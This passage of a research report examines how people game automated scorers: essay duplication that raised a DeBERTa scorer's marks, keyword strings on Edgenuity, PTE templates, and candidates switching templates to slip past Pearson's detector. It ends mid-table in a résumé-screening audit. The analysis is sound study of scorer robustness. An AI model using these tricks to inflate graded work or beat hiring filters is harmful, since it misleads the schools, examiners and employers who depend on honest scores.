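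### Measuring one trick at a time

Contests like these show that somebody can fool a scorer, but they are a poor guide to how much any one trick is worth. Each essay in the 2001 study was a new text, often with several tricks in it, and nobody knows what it would have scored without them. Higgins and Heilman published a more systematic method in 2014, which Cahill and colleagues describe. It uses software to apply a gaming strategy to real responses and then compares the scores. In its simplest form the measure is

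susceptibility = average of (score after the edit − score before the edit)

Higgins and Heilman simulated strategies for fooling three open-source programs that had done best in a competition for scoring short answers. The strategies included making answers longer, reusing words from the question and adding general academic vocabulary. Some of these simple strategies had a significant effect, and the programs differed greatly in how susceptible they were. Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody can estimate a program's susceptibility from its design alone, so its owner has to test it.

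The method takes little effort, and it can isolate the effect of a single edit because each response is compared with its own edited version. It assumes that the edit doesn't improve the response. That assumption is safe for a pasted paragraph but less safe for longer answers in general, since the extra length may add facts. The method also tests only the tricks that somebody has thought of.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025), both of ETS, ran a simulation of this kind on a newer type of scorer. They further trained DeBERTa, a neural language model, on 15,528 essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12 with human marks from 1 to 6. This is the scorer mentioned earlier that rewarded duplicated text. Its agreement with the human marks on 10,356 other essays was 0.87,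 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They used software to edit each of these test essays in seven ways.

| Edit | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Include the whole essay three times | +1.28 |
| Include the whole essay twice | +0.93 |
| Add a pompous paragraph | −0.05 |
| Shuffle the passages between line breaks | −0.06 |
| Add ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 |
| Add words typical of low-scoring essays | −0.13 |
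| Shuffle all the words | −2.10 |

The pompous paragraph was the same for every essay and began "Conceptual dynamics often emerge through the oscillations of undefined frameworks". It resembles text from a BABEL essay, but it did not raise scores here. Ravindran and Choi ranked words by how much more likely they were to appear in essays scored 4 to 6 than in those scored 1 to 3, then drew the ten at random from the top 100. These lowered scores almost as much as the words associated with low scores, most of which were misspellings. Ravindran and Choi suggest that the model, unlike a word counter, considers words in context and discounts those that don't belong.

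Shuffling the passages had little effect either, which recalls McGee's backwards biology essay. This was a gentler test than his, since shuffling would hardly change an essay with few line breaks. The large drop from shuffling all the words shows that the model depends on the order of nearby words, but it may make little use of the order of the argument.

Repeating an essay's text worked as well as it had for the writers in 2001. Nearly 80% of the essays gained at least a point when the text appeared twice, and about 10% gained two. With three copies, about half gained one point and 40% gained two. Essays that human raters had given a 2 or a 3 rose by an average of 1.4 to 1.5 points, while those at 6 gained almost nothing because 6 was the top score.

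Ravindran and Choi conclude that language models have made essay scoring more accurate without making it reliably harder to game. Their experiment is narrow support for such a general claim, because they tested only one model and one pompous paragraph. A model trained on human marks may also behave differently from an LLM judge that works from a prompt. They tested the model without a filter, though they accept that simple software can detect duplicated text, and ETS has had a flag for repeated paragraphs for years. Still, the result shows that a scorer can agree closely with human raters on honest essays and also reward a trick that wouldn't fool any of those raters.

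The software applied each edit to every essay, but a student who could check the score would keep an edit only when it helped. Checking would make little difference for the pompous paragraph, whose effect varied between essays with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. If the effects followed a normal distribution, keeping only the gains would turn the average loss of 0.05 into an average gain of about 0.06. Copying the essay lowered very few scores, so a student who had heard about the trick could use it on the first attempt without checking.

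## What do students do when they can resubmit for a new score?

The experts who wrote essays to fool e-rater knew roughly how it worked and wanted to expose its weaknesses, but most students who use such programs just want a better mark. Many schools and universities now give students software that scores a draft within seconds and lets them revise and resubmit it, usually for practice.

Students vary a lot in how often they resubmit. *Probing into Students' Use of Automated Feedback in Essay Revision* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) cites research on two American tools. Users of Pearson's WriteToLearn submitted 4.5 drafts on average, while most users of ETS's Criterion submitted an essay once and never revised it. These figures reveal little about what students changed between drafts, which only a few small studies have examined closely.

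### Trying to beat the ETIPS scorer

*Students' Experiences with an Automated Essay Scorer* (Scharber, Dexter and Riedel, 2008) followed 25 trainee English teachers at an American university as they worked through two online exercises from a system called ETIPS. Each exercise described a fictional school and asked three short questions about using technology to teach there. Only the instructor's mark counted, but before handing in an answer, trainees could ask a program to predict whether that mark would be 0, 1 or 2. The program also showed a bar chart of how likely each mark was and a short description of a good answer.

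Using the scorer was optional, but 23 of the 25 students did. They submitted an average of 3.6 drafts per question in the first exercise and 1.9 in the second. On the first question, they submitted nearly five drafts each, and 81% of the scores were zeros. When Scharber and colleagues asked how the scores had affected their final answers, 16 of the 24 who replied described trying to please and then beat the scorer. Nine said they had used it and then given up.

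The logs show how trainees tried to "beat the scorer". Stacy wrote eight versions of her first answer, adding facts about the school, wording from the task and a statistic on pupils' achievement. She got 0 every time. "I became a human robot," she said afterwards. Her instructor gave the answer a 2. Adam tried a summary containing keywords from the marking rubric, which also got a 0. The only revision that raised any of his scores added an example from the school's own information, as the rubric asked.

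This scorer was too inaccurate for trainees to learn much from it, whether they were trying to improve their work or game the score. Its predictions were typically about a point below the instructor's marks, on a scale with only three values. A third trainee, Mitch, remembered tiny changes sometimes moving his score while real improvements did nothing, but according to the log, none of his revisions had raised a score.

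Two of the researchers marked successive drafts by the four trainees they had interviewed and found no improvement in the answers, although most of the drafts had room for it. They don't seem to have marked the drafts blind, and their scale from 0 to 2 could easily have missed a small gain. Across the whole group, people who submitted more drafts in the first exercise got higher marks from the instructor (rank correlation 0.42), but this pattern disappeared in the second exercise. Conscientious students probably revise more and also write better answers to begin with, so the correlation is weak evidence that resubmitting helped.

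### Two points higher in Project Topeka

Scores rose in Project Topeka, an essay-writing platform for American seventh and eighth graders, funded by the Gates Foundation. The program scored each essay from 1 to 4 on each of four traits (evidence, claim, organisation and language), for a total of 4 to 16. Pupils usually wrote a first draft without help, then revised it using instant scores and comments. They could resubmit as often as they liked until the teacher closed the assignment.

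Greene Nolan and Vang (2023), in *Automated Essay Scoring in Middle School Writing*, compared the first and final versions of essays by 958 pupils and found an average gain of 2.21 points. Pupils who started at the minimum score of 4 typically finished at 8 or 9. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because a pupil with the lowest possible score can only go up, and some first versions must have been rushed.

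Much less of the gain carried over to a new essay. Among 590 pupils who went on to a second topic, the first version of the second essay scored only 0.67 points higher than the first version of the first. These were not exactly the same pupils as the 958, but the difference in gains is large. It suggests that few pupils had become much better writers or learnt a trick that works on any essay, since either would have raised their first score on the new topic.

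To compare the program with people, Greene Nolan and Vang had 16 teachers who knew the platform mark 160 essays by other teachers' students. The teachers gave an average of 7.61 points, and the program gave 8.80. The gap was widest for language (0.53 points) and organisation (0.38), and narrowest for claims (0.11). Teachers complained that the program picked out linking words even where the ideas on either side didn't connect. They also thought its line-by-line comments led students to fix single sentences and leave the essay incoherent. Some had tried to work out its criteria and trick it, or had asked their students to try.

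A program that scores revised essays higher than teachers do may be just as lenient with first drafts, so its leniency doesn't necessarily mean that pupils have gamed it. If pupils were learning to write to raise the program's score, the gap between its scores and teachers' marks should grow as they revise. Checking that would require teachers' marks for both the first and last versions of the same essays.

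### Watching six pupils revise

Moore and MacArthur (2016) studied the process more closely in *Student Use of Automated Essay Evaluation Technology During Revision*, asking six pupils to think aloud as they revised. The pupils were 12 to 14 years old and attended a small private school for children with learning, attention or mild behavioural difficulties. Each worked on two essays in MY Access!, a commercial program that gave scores of up to 6, general advice and grammar corrections.

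One boy, JD, had submitted his persuasive essay nine times before the session. Some drafts differed only by a corrected spelling or an added comma. He said he resubmitted after every change or two to see whether the score had gone up. This method of changing one thing at a time suits a scorer with many features, though a comma is too small a change to reveal much. A girl called Kara instead revised for 35 minutes before first submitting her essay.

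Most of the six pupils used the score mainly to decide whether to stop or keep revising. Those with top or nearly top marks did little further work on content, except for one boy who was trying to clear grammar warnings. Those with lower marks read the general advice and acted on it, for example by adding dialogue to a story or a call to action to an argument. Moore and MacArthur judged that 49 of the pupils' 57 changes beyond spelling and grammar improved the text, 17 of them substantially. This is among the better evidence for honest revision, but it comes from only six children, and the researchers rated individual changes rather than comparing whole essays blind.

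The grammar checker did worse, and 11 of the 19 surface corrections it prompted were unsuccessful. In one case it flagged a sentence about summer homework for a "clause error" that even the researchers struggled to identify. AJ, the boy who had written the sentence, rephrased it and checked it again. The warning disappeared, so he moved on. But the new sentence was worse. It had an extra comma and told pupils to add a book report to the book report. AJ took the missing warning as proof that he had fixed the problem, and wasn't trying to cheat anyone.

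### Ten drafts on Pigai

Pigai, the largest essay-scoring service in China, had marked about 900 million essays by June 2022. By default, vocabulary makes up 43% of its score, sentences 28%, structure 22% and content 7%, according to Shen, Shi and colleagues in *From process to product*. These weights give a student who wants points quickly good reason to start with longer or rarer words.

In *Does the Automated Essay Scoring System Reduce Motivation to Learn English Writing?*, Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 29 undergraduates how much effort they put into each part of an essay on Pigai, on a scale from −2 to 2. Sentences averaged 0.45 and vocabulary 0.37, but structure averaged only 0.07 and theme −0.07. Gui and colleagues conclude that students cater to the scorer by using as many advanced words and sentences as they can. However, the differences are modest, and these students might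 also use impressive words when a person marks their work.

Wang and Zhang traced the revisions of Xiang, a first-year accounting student who submitted ten drafts of an essay in the 30 minutes she had to revise it. She had written "I think we should go to school", and Pigai listed some other verbs and phrases. Although she knew nothing was wrong with "I think", she changed it to "I regard that", then "I deem", then "I deem that" and finally "I reckon that". She chose "reckon" because it seemed rarer and might make her vocabulary look more complex.

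Xiang also did a lot of ordinary editing in the same half hour. She removed stray spaces, corrected a preposition, replaced a vague "it" with "the smartphone" and added words to connect her points. Nine of the 17 changes Wang and Zhang counted were her own ideas rather than suggestions from Pigai. They judged 14 of the 17 successful, generously including "reckon". Xiang said that watching her score climb felt like a great reward. A classmate, Liao, submitted two drafts, saw no change in his score and lost faith in the feedback. Wang and Zhang chose these two as examples of keen and reluctant revisers in a class of 32, of whom they counted 19 as keen.

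Shen and colleagues looked more broadly at what students change. They taught 42 first-year English majors with Pigai for a semester, allowed unlimited revisions, and compared the first and final drafts of three essays. The students acted on 70% of the errors that Pigai pointed out, but on only 17% of its optional suggestions, nearly all of which were synonyms. Because Pigai made almost four times as many optional suggestions as corrections, the final drafts contained similar numbers of responses to errors (438) and to optional suggestions (381).

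Swapping in a synonym isn't necessarily gaming either. Chen, one of the stronger students, told the researchers he considered whether a recommended word suited the sentence or was merely uncommon. People learning a language are supposed to try out new words, and some of the 381 changes were presumably good.

The students also seem to have learnt something. In new essays at the end of the semester, the share of clauses without errors had risen from 39% to 51% in the weaker group and from 50% to 54% in the stronger one. People did the counting, so the gain doesn't depend on Pigai's scores. But the students also had a weekly writing class, and there was no comparison group without Pigai. Essays with fewer errors also aren't necessarily better.

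### Feedback that asks for evidence

The eRevise system is meant to prompt deeper changes, using expert-written messages that ask pupils to add evidence or explain how it supports their claim. *eRevis(ing)* (Wang, Matsumura and colleagues, 2020), a study of 143 fifth and sixth graders, found that most pupils made changes in line with the message they got, but few of these changes made the essay substantially better. When asked for more evidence, pupils whose essays hardly improved often repeated what they had already said or added facts that weren't in the article. When asked to explain their evidence, many just paraphrased it. These pupils were probably doing their best, but a program that only counted words or sentences would still have rewarded their changes.

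A later version addresses this by giving feedback on the revision itself. The feedback can include a comment that the evidence a pupil added is very similar to what was there before. *eRevise+RF* (Liu, Litman and colleagues, 2025) reports on classes in grades 4 to 8 that wrote three drafts with this feedback. For 172 pupils who wrote about fighting poverty in Kenya, both the program and trained people counted the evidence in every draft.

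| Average per essay | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence, program's count | 2.56 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Pieces of evidence, human count | 2.20 | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| Specific examples, program's count | 8.81 | 12.21 | 13.98 |
| Specific examples, human count | 9.00 | 12.04 | 13.59 |

The program's count of pieces of evidence rose by 0.78 and the human count by 0.73. For specific examples, the rises were 5.17 and 4.59. So people confirmed roughly nine-tenths of the improvement that the program found. Project Topeka's gains still need this kind of check. The comparison doesn't show that the feedback caused the improvement, because every class received it and pupils might have added evidence on a second attempt anyway. More evidence also doesn't always make a better argument, since a pupil can list facts without using them.

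The close match is more impressive because the program counts so crudely. It looks at eight words at a time and records a piece of evidence if any of them resembles a word on a list for that topic. A pupil who knew this could presumably type a few of those words instead of writing an essay, but Liu and colleagues give no indication that anyone did.

### Keywords for full marks on Edgenuity

Some students learned to exploit the automated grader on Edgenuity, an American platform for online courses. Monica Chin's article *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* (The Verge, September 2020) describes a 12-year-old called Lazare who got 50 out of 100 for a short answer in history. The mark arrived so quickly that his mother, a history professor, realised no teacher could have read it. They worked out that the program checked for particular words. From then on, Lazare wrote two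 proper sentences followed by a string of possibly relevant words, and he got full marks.

Other students told Chin they had found similar tricks, such as pasting the question into the answer box, assuming it contained some of the right words. Edgenuity didn't answer her requests for comment, but according to its help pages, answers to some questions got full marks if they included at least one keyword and zero if they didn't, while answers to others were marked by how many keywords they included.

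Lazare needed very few queries because the rule was simple. The ETIPS trainees had far more education and tried much harder, but their scorer compared many features of an answer with those of earlier marked ones, and no single edit reliably changed the score. Chin's report covers only a handful of students, so it shows that the trick worked but not how many people used it. The case is also more serious than one involving a practice tool, because the scores could count towards a child's grade.

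### Checking with a detector first

Before handing in their work, some students also run it through a public AI-writing detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The detector serves as a surrogate judge that they can query freely, though their school may use a different one that reaches a different verdict. Honest students have reason to do this too. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that seven early detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 essays that people had written for an English test. A student who rewords her own essay until a detector clears it is gaming the detector, since the rewording doesn't change who wrote the essay, but she is also correcting a false verdict. The detector's result would look the same if she had reworded a machine-written essay to hide its origin.

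### Honest corrections or service to the scorer?

Students' comments suggest that they are learning to write for the scorer, but their revisions mostly look like small, honest corrections. The ETIPS trainees talked about beating the scorer but mainly added examples and details. Xiang looked for a rarer verb and tidied up her essay along the way. The simplest explanation is that students try to raise their scores in whatever way the feedback suggests, correcting errors if it points them out and trying synonyms if it offers them. Deliberate tricks would then become common only when somebody finds one that is easy and works nearly every time, as on Edgenuity.

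Even honest corrections may not make an essay better. Ernst (2025), in *The Effects of Automated Writing Evaluation Technology on Improving Student Writing*, tested this by simulating students' revisions himself. He ran 80 first-year university essays through EasyBib Plus, a writing tool that flags problems and suggests changes, and accepted about 29 suggestions per essay at his own discretion. Four writing instructors, who didn't know that a program was involved, then chose the better version of each essay. They preferred the edited version in only 24 of the 80 pairs. Two instructors were almost evenly split, and the other two strongly favoured the originals. All four described the differences as slight, so the edits probably did little harm, but they didn't help. Students who knew what they had meant to say might have chosen better edits.

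Ernst cites a more encouraging 2006 experiment by the ETIPS researchers, in which trainee teachers who used the automated scorer got higher final marks from human raters. That result is hard to reconcile with the later study, in which marks stayed flat across successive drafts, but the later study included only four people, too few to outweigh an experiment.

Much larger collections of essays can't settle the question, because they contain only the program's own scores. Moore and MacArthur make this criticism of an analysis of 30,000 essays from Criterion, in which revised essays improved on the traits that Criterion measures. These services often keep every draft, so settling the question would only require blind human scores for the first and last versions of a few hundred essays.

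## How do language-test candidates learn what the scorer rewards?

Candidates for an official language test get a score only after sitting the whole test, whereas some pupils can add a comma to a practice essay and check their score again. The Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE), which universities and the Australian immigration authorities accept as proof of English, takes about two hours at a test centre. A computer does most of the scoring. Within about two days, candidates get an overall score and one each for reading, listening, speaking and writing, on a scale from 10 to 90. They can take the test up to 12 times in 12 months, according to the *PTE retake guide* by Prepex, a preparation company.

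A candidate would learn little about the scorer even from 12 results. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* lists 22 types of question, so each of the four skill scores combines several tasks, and the questions differ between sittings. If a candidate's writing score rises by five points after she memorises a new introduction, she can't tell whether the introduction, an easier question or a month of practice raised it.

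### Coaching firms and forums pool results

A coaching firm could learn much more than a single candidate. It could give a new essay template, a memorised text with gaps for the topic, to a randomly chosen half of its 1,000 clients. If clients' writing scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the firm could detect a gain of two points. Random assignment matters because if clients chose for themselves, the weakest writers might be the most likely to use the template, which could make a good template look useless. It is unclear whether any firm runs such trials.

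Candidates also share what they know for free. For the Pearson report *Test Taker Perspectives*, Barrow (2025) surveyed 663 people who had taken a trial version of the PTE and interviewed 20 of them. Free preparation materials were the most common resource, and people often combined them with social media groups. One interviewee said of other candidates, "whatever they remember, they just pop it up on social media". The interviewee meant the test questions. Knowing the questions helps people prepare answers but doesn't teach them how the computer scores those answers. Another interviewee recommended Pearson's materials to beginners, and forums to experienced candidates looking for "useful tips and tricks".

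Some candidates can practise with an automated scorer. The teacher who runs TOEFL Resources reports that ETS, which makes the TOEFL English test, licensed its essay-scoring program, e-rater, to KMF, a Chinese preparation website that gives students in China cheap access to it. Those students could adjust their essays to the same program that helped to mark the TOEFL.

### A 225-word essay with four gaps

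Memorising a complete essay only helps if the right question comes up, and the PTE draws on a large pool of questions. A template avoids this problem. Samant and colleagues print one from the internet that begins with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a gap. It has about 225 words and four gaps. The PTE essay task asks for 200 to 300 words, so a candidate can produce a full-length essay by putting a phrase in each gap. In an essay on school uniforms, the main argument might be that uniforms contribute to discipline and bring "numerous other benefits in various fields".

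The text is full of proxy features such as rare words, linking phrases and varied sentences. It also contains mistakes ("such an essential attributes"), which anyone who memorizes it will presumably reproduce.

Speaking templates are cruder. In one task, candidates have 25 seconds to study a picture or chart and 40 seconds to describe it. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) quotes a template that starts "I have a beautiful picture in front of me", lists three colours and three numbers, and ends with the claim that the picture is very informative. Some candidates choose the colours and numbers before they see the picture. Candidates use similar scripts to retell a short lecture.

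Hughes and Clesham, who describe Pearson's own work on the problem, say that the picture script doesn't score particularly well. Candidates probably use it because it keeps them from falling silent. The PTE marks pronunciation and fluency separately from content, and weak speakers can recite a rehearsed text more smoothly than they can describe an unfamiliar chart.

Other templates cover only part of an answer. TOEFL Resources describes teaching students to open a paragraph with "To begin with", the topic, and a claim that it improves our physical condition. This opening suits essays on modern diets or living in the country, and suits essays on the internet less well. Students then add a memorised sentence about the value of health. Five or six such pairs cover most questions, and a student who uses one in each of two paragraphs has 15 to 20% of the essay in perfect English. Students who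 can afford it hire a teacher to write sentences that nobody else will use.

### What people change when they retake the test

Knoch, Huisman and colleagues (2020), in *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices*, interviewed 60 people who had recently taken the Pearson Test of English (PTE) more than once. They changed their preparation based on their last result. They made more significant improvements in speaking than in any other skill, using various strategies, some unrelated to speaking better English. Pearson funded the research, which ran from 2017 to 2018 according to the University of Melbourne's *Test Preparation Practices and Their Links to Score Gains*.

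*A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation* (Zou, Zheng and Wang, 2025) describes those strategies in more detail. Many of the candidates had worked on fluency and pronunciation, often because a coach or a high-scoring friend had told them that faster speech earns more points. Some said that practising particular speaking tasks had raised their scores dramatically. Many also talked to voice recognition systems such as Google's, trying to understand how a machine would interpret their speech.

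The interviews are better evidence of what candidates tried than of what worked. Candidates often retake a test after an unluckily low score, so their next score would tend to be higher even without new preparation. They had also had more time to learn English, and they judged for themselves which activity had helped.

Not all of these methods were gaming. Speaking to Google until it gets the words right may well make a person easier to understand. Practising a task can remove an unfair handicap for a candidate who speaks good English but has never had to summarise a lecture in 40 seconds. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose classification Zou and colleagues use, counted such practice as legitimate preparation, unlike learning tricks that hide a lack of ability.

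Commercial coaching didn't achieve much in the one small study that Zou and colleagues describe. In 2014, Ma followed 25 undergraduates at a preparation centre in Beijing who took the PTE twice, about six months apart. She found a small gain in listening and writing, which six months of ordinary study might also have produced.

### Speaking like a robot

Candidates also pick up beliefs about the scorer that are probably false. Hughes and Clesham report that some put on a British accent, speak robotically or talk unnaturally fast because someone has told them that the computer prefers it. When asked to repeat a sentence, some deliberately say only part of it because they believe that saying the rest gives them more chances to make a mistake. Others have learnt to avoid silence, so they repeat phrases or add irrelevant material until the time runs out.

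Hughes and Clesham attribute tactics such as using a robotic voice or a fake accent to wrong assumptions about the scoring system, not to a wish to cheat. They report no experiment on whether either tactic changes the score, so their claim that the assumptions are wrong rests on Pearson's knowledge of its own system. The advice to talk fast may exaggerate something true, since fluency does count towards the score. One of Barrow's interviewees had concluded that a good answer needs as few pauses as possible between sentences.

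When candidates pool advice, mistaken beliefs about what the scorer rewards can spread as easily as useful tricks. A candidate who practises for three months, puts on an accent and then passes may recommend the accent. Her friends see that she passed and remember her advice, while those who try it and fail are less likely to post about it. Uncertainty about the task makes this worse. Zou and colleagues interviewed ten Chinese candidates and found that confusion about some of the questions led people to adopt methods unrelated to the skill being tested.

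### Do memorised passages raise scores?

The strongest sign that memorised text raises automated scores comes from the GRE. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, summarise research they published in 2012 on how e-rater and human raters score different groups. On essays giving an opinion on an issue, candidates from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters, a gap of 0.45 points on a six-point scale. Perelman later described the gap as over half a point, with d = 0.60, but d measures it in standard deviations rather than points.

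*Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2014) found the same gap in issue essays from 2009 and 2010.

| Test centre in | Essays | Human average | e-rater average |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 |

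Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that coaching schools in mainland China were having students memorise large chunks of correct but generic English, which a human rater would mark down as off topic but e-rater would reward. They pointed out that Taiwan shares a language with the mainland but has no such gap between human and e-rater scores. The gap was also smaller for essays that criticise a given argument, where generic text is presumably harder to fit in.

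Both comparisons are weaker than they look. The Hechinger Report notes that e-rater also inflated TOEFL essay scores from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea, so Taiwan isn't a consistent exception. The point about argument essays conflicts with a review by ETS's own raters of the essays on which e-rater and people had disagreed most. The raters found "shell text", meaning reusable framing sentences, throughout the essays from China, particularly in the argument essays. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports these comments, as quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*.

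Ramineni and colleagues offer another explanation. Essays from China were longer than average and used more sophisticated vocabulary, but also contained more language errors. In e-rater's weighted sum, length can compensate for errors, but human raters seemed to apply rules. A rater might, for example, give an essay with serious errors no more than a 3, however long it is. If so, e-rater would overrate any long, ambitious essay full of mistakes, even if the writer had memorised nothing.

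The two explanations are compatible. Memorised paragraphs would add length and rare words, while the candidate's own sentences would contain the errors. The raters also said they are trained to treat shell text neutrally and look for ideas beyond it. If e-rater gives points for that text and human raters don't, their scores will differ.

Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, tested the effect of shell text more directly. They used a program to detect it in over 200,000 GRE essays, then had some of the essays marked again. They found no evidence that shell text had affected the official scores. But those scores came only from human raters, under the arrangement that Monaghan and Bridgeman had recommended. The result therefore suggests that shell text didn't mislead human raters, but doesn't show whether it raised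 e-rater's scores. Coaching probably accounts for part of the gap in mainland China, but nobody has shown how much. It would help to know whether, among essays from China, e-rater's scores exceed human scores by more when the essays contain more shell text.

### Pearson's zero for templates

Until recently, most PTE answers had no human rater to notice a template. From the start in 2009, the program gave zero to answers that were too short, unintelligible or completely off topic, which stopped basic templates. But according to Hughes and Clesham, newer templates can look relevant even to an expert who reads only one of them.

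In 2022, after more than five years of research, Pearson introduced software to detect memorised text in essays, picture descriptions and retold lectures. Pearson first had to build a collection of templates. For essays, a program compared many candidates' answers and extracted the passages they shared. Researchers then checked that these weren't ordinary phrases such as "in conclusion". Pearson says it can trace every essay template in the collection to a preparation website or forum. For the speaking tasks, people built the collection by labelling answers. The same templates appeared in answers to many different questions, which suggested that candidates were learning all-purpose texts rather than answers to leaked questions.

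The software gives each answer a gaming score from 0 to 1. A higher score means that a human rater would be more likely to call the answer gamed. The score depends on how closely the answer resembles known templates, how densely the copied text is packed, how much of the content is original and how coherent the answer is. If the score passes a threshold, the answer automatically gets a mark of zero.

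Samant and colleagues explain how such a detector works on essays. It moves along the text a few words at a time and compares each sequence with the question and a collection of templates, allowing for small differences. Words that match neither count as the candidate's own. A classifier then uses the number and percentage of these words to decide whether the essay relies heavily on templates. A candidate can avoid detection by writing more of the essay herself, which is what Pearson wants, or by finding a template that isn't in the collection.

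A detector for heavily templated essays was trained on 213 essays and tested on another 106. It flagged 32 of the test essays, all of which people had also labelled as heavily templated. But it missed another 23 that people had labelled this way, so it caught only 58% of the 55. Pearson accepts many misses because a false alarm could keep an honest candidate from getting a visa or a university place.

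### Sixteen disputed essays

Hughes and Clesham report a larger check, in which two people independently judged 2,000 randomly selected essays without seeing the gaming score. Of the 1,530 essays they agreed on, the software flagged 16 that both had cleared of gaming. In a second check, on 1,000 spoken answers, the two raters agreed on 823, and the software flagged none that they had cleared.

Pearson then reviewed the 16 essays, found significant amounts of template text in every one, and reclassified them all as correct flags. That may be right, because raters often miss a template the first time they see it. But Pearson was judging its own system, and it seems to have applied a looser standard than usual. Its normal rule for human raters requires that much of the answer be memorised and that the rest neither address the question adequately nor show a good-faith attempt to answer it. Hughes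 and Clesham give only the template text as the reason for reclassifying the 16 essays.

Hughes and Clesham also put the initial false-alarm rate at 1.04%, or 16 of 1,530 essays. This understates the risk to honest candidates, because the 1,530 include essays that both raters had flagged, which could not be false alarms. They don't say how many essays both raters cleared. In a separate set of 4,000 essays that Samant and colleagues describe, two raters agreed about 3,090 and cleared only 23% of those. If raters cleared the same share of the 1,530, the 16 false alarms would be about 4.6% of the cleared essays. The 4,000 essays may have been unusually suspicious, so the true figure could be much lower.

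The comparison also leaves out 470 essays and 177 spoken answers on which the raters disagreed. Those are presumably the hardest cases, and many may have no right answer. In the set of 4,000, the raters agreed 77% of the time, compared with about 59% expected by chance.

### New templates after each update

Candidates adapted quickly to Samant and colleagues' detector. After its first release, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily, but recent answers and social media showed that many people had switched to new templates. Influencers and forums were telling people that the "algorithm had changed". Each update of the detector caused a jump in flags, followed by another decline. Pearson has kept the percentages and dates secret, so outsiders can't tell how long an update remains effective.

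The pooled learning is easier to see here than in the interviews. Some candidates got unexpectedly low scores with a popular template and others heard about it, so no candidate needed to work out what the detector measured.

The advice has improved in one respect, as online videos increasingly tell candidates that a template alone won't get a high score. They say candidates also need to address the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid errors in what they add. *How to get Superior English Score in PTE Academic*, a page by the coaching firm EduBenchmark, now lists memorised templates among candidates' biggest mistakes. As templates require more original writing, some candidates may find it easier to learn to write than to rely on one.

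### People mark the content

From late 2024, Pearson also had human raters score the content of every picture description and retold lecture. The rater sees whether the software found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If the rater and the computer disagree about the content score, a senior rater decides. The teacher at TOEFL Resources counted at least 37 uses of "templated responses" in Pearson's webinar about the change.

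Hughes and Clesham tried the new arrangement in a field test with 998 people. Speaking scores under the old and new methods had a correlation of 0.95, and they conclude that honest candidates will see no difference. The correlation doesn't establish this, because it would be just as high if the new method lowered every score by five points. Even if the averages and spreads were identical, a person's two scores would typically differ by 0.3 standard deviations. The field test is also weak evidence of how well raters and software catch gaming together, because people in a field test have less reason to recite templates and the raters in this one didn't see the software's warnings.

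On 7 August 2025, Pearson introduced further changes meant to catch copied or unoriginal answers (Pearson, 2025). People now mark content in seven of the 22 question types, including the essay. Pronunciation and fluency are still scored only by computer, which Pearson says protects candidates from prejudice about accents. Candidates who speak robotically to suit the computer are therefore right that no person marks how they sound.

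Individual candidates can now use an official practice scorer too. On 1 September 2026, Pearson (2026) launched Official PTE AI Practice, which gives an immediate score and feedback on every question. A candidate can record the same answer in her normal voice and in a robotic one, and see which scores higher. She can also test templates, but one that scores well in practice may not do so in the exam, where a person will also mark the content.

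## Can job applicants learn what a hiring filter rewards?

A job applicant usually hears nothing or gets a rejection weeks later without reasons, whereas a PTE candidate who fails still gets a set of scores. Silence could mean that a program screened the applicant out, that a recruiter glanced at her résumé and moved on, or that the employer had already found somebody.

Suppose an applicant gets interviews from 5% of her applications. Each outcome then carries 0.29 bits of information on average, about a ninth of what a score from 1 to 6 can carry. Suppose she also writes a new version of her résumé that would double her chances to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, she would have to send each version to about 430 employers. If the new version raised her chances only to 6%, she would need more than 8,000 applications with each.

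Even these figures assume that every employer uses the same filter. A student can resubmit an essay to the same program, but a job applicant's next application usually goes through a different filter with different requirements. She may well get a job by sending out hundreds of applications, but she won't learn much about why she got it.

### Practising on a stand-in

Applicants who get no feedback from a hiring filter can get it from a surrogate judge, such as a résumé scanner or a chatbot. A résumé scanner is a website that compares a résumé with a job advert and returns a match score, often with a list of missing keywords. A chatbot can do much the same if the applicant pastes in both texts and asks for a score. Applicants also share advice. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) cites reports of people taking classes on how to get past AI hiring filters.

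Practising on a surrogate helps only if a higher score there means a better result from the employer's filter. The direct test would be to raise some résumés' scores on a scanner, then run both versions through filters that employers use. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) didn't do this in *Can AI Judge You?*, but they gave the same résumés to four language models, so their audit shows how well lessons from one model apply to another.

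A language model wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields such as software, law and medicine, giving each résumé every qualification its job required. The researchers then made 14 variants of each one, removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three desirable ones. That made 210 résumés, and each of four models evaluated every résumé 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

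For a mid-level software engineer, they estimated how much each edit changed the score out of 100.

| Edit | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove database experience | −7.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −19.6 |
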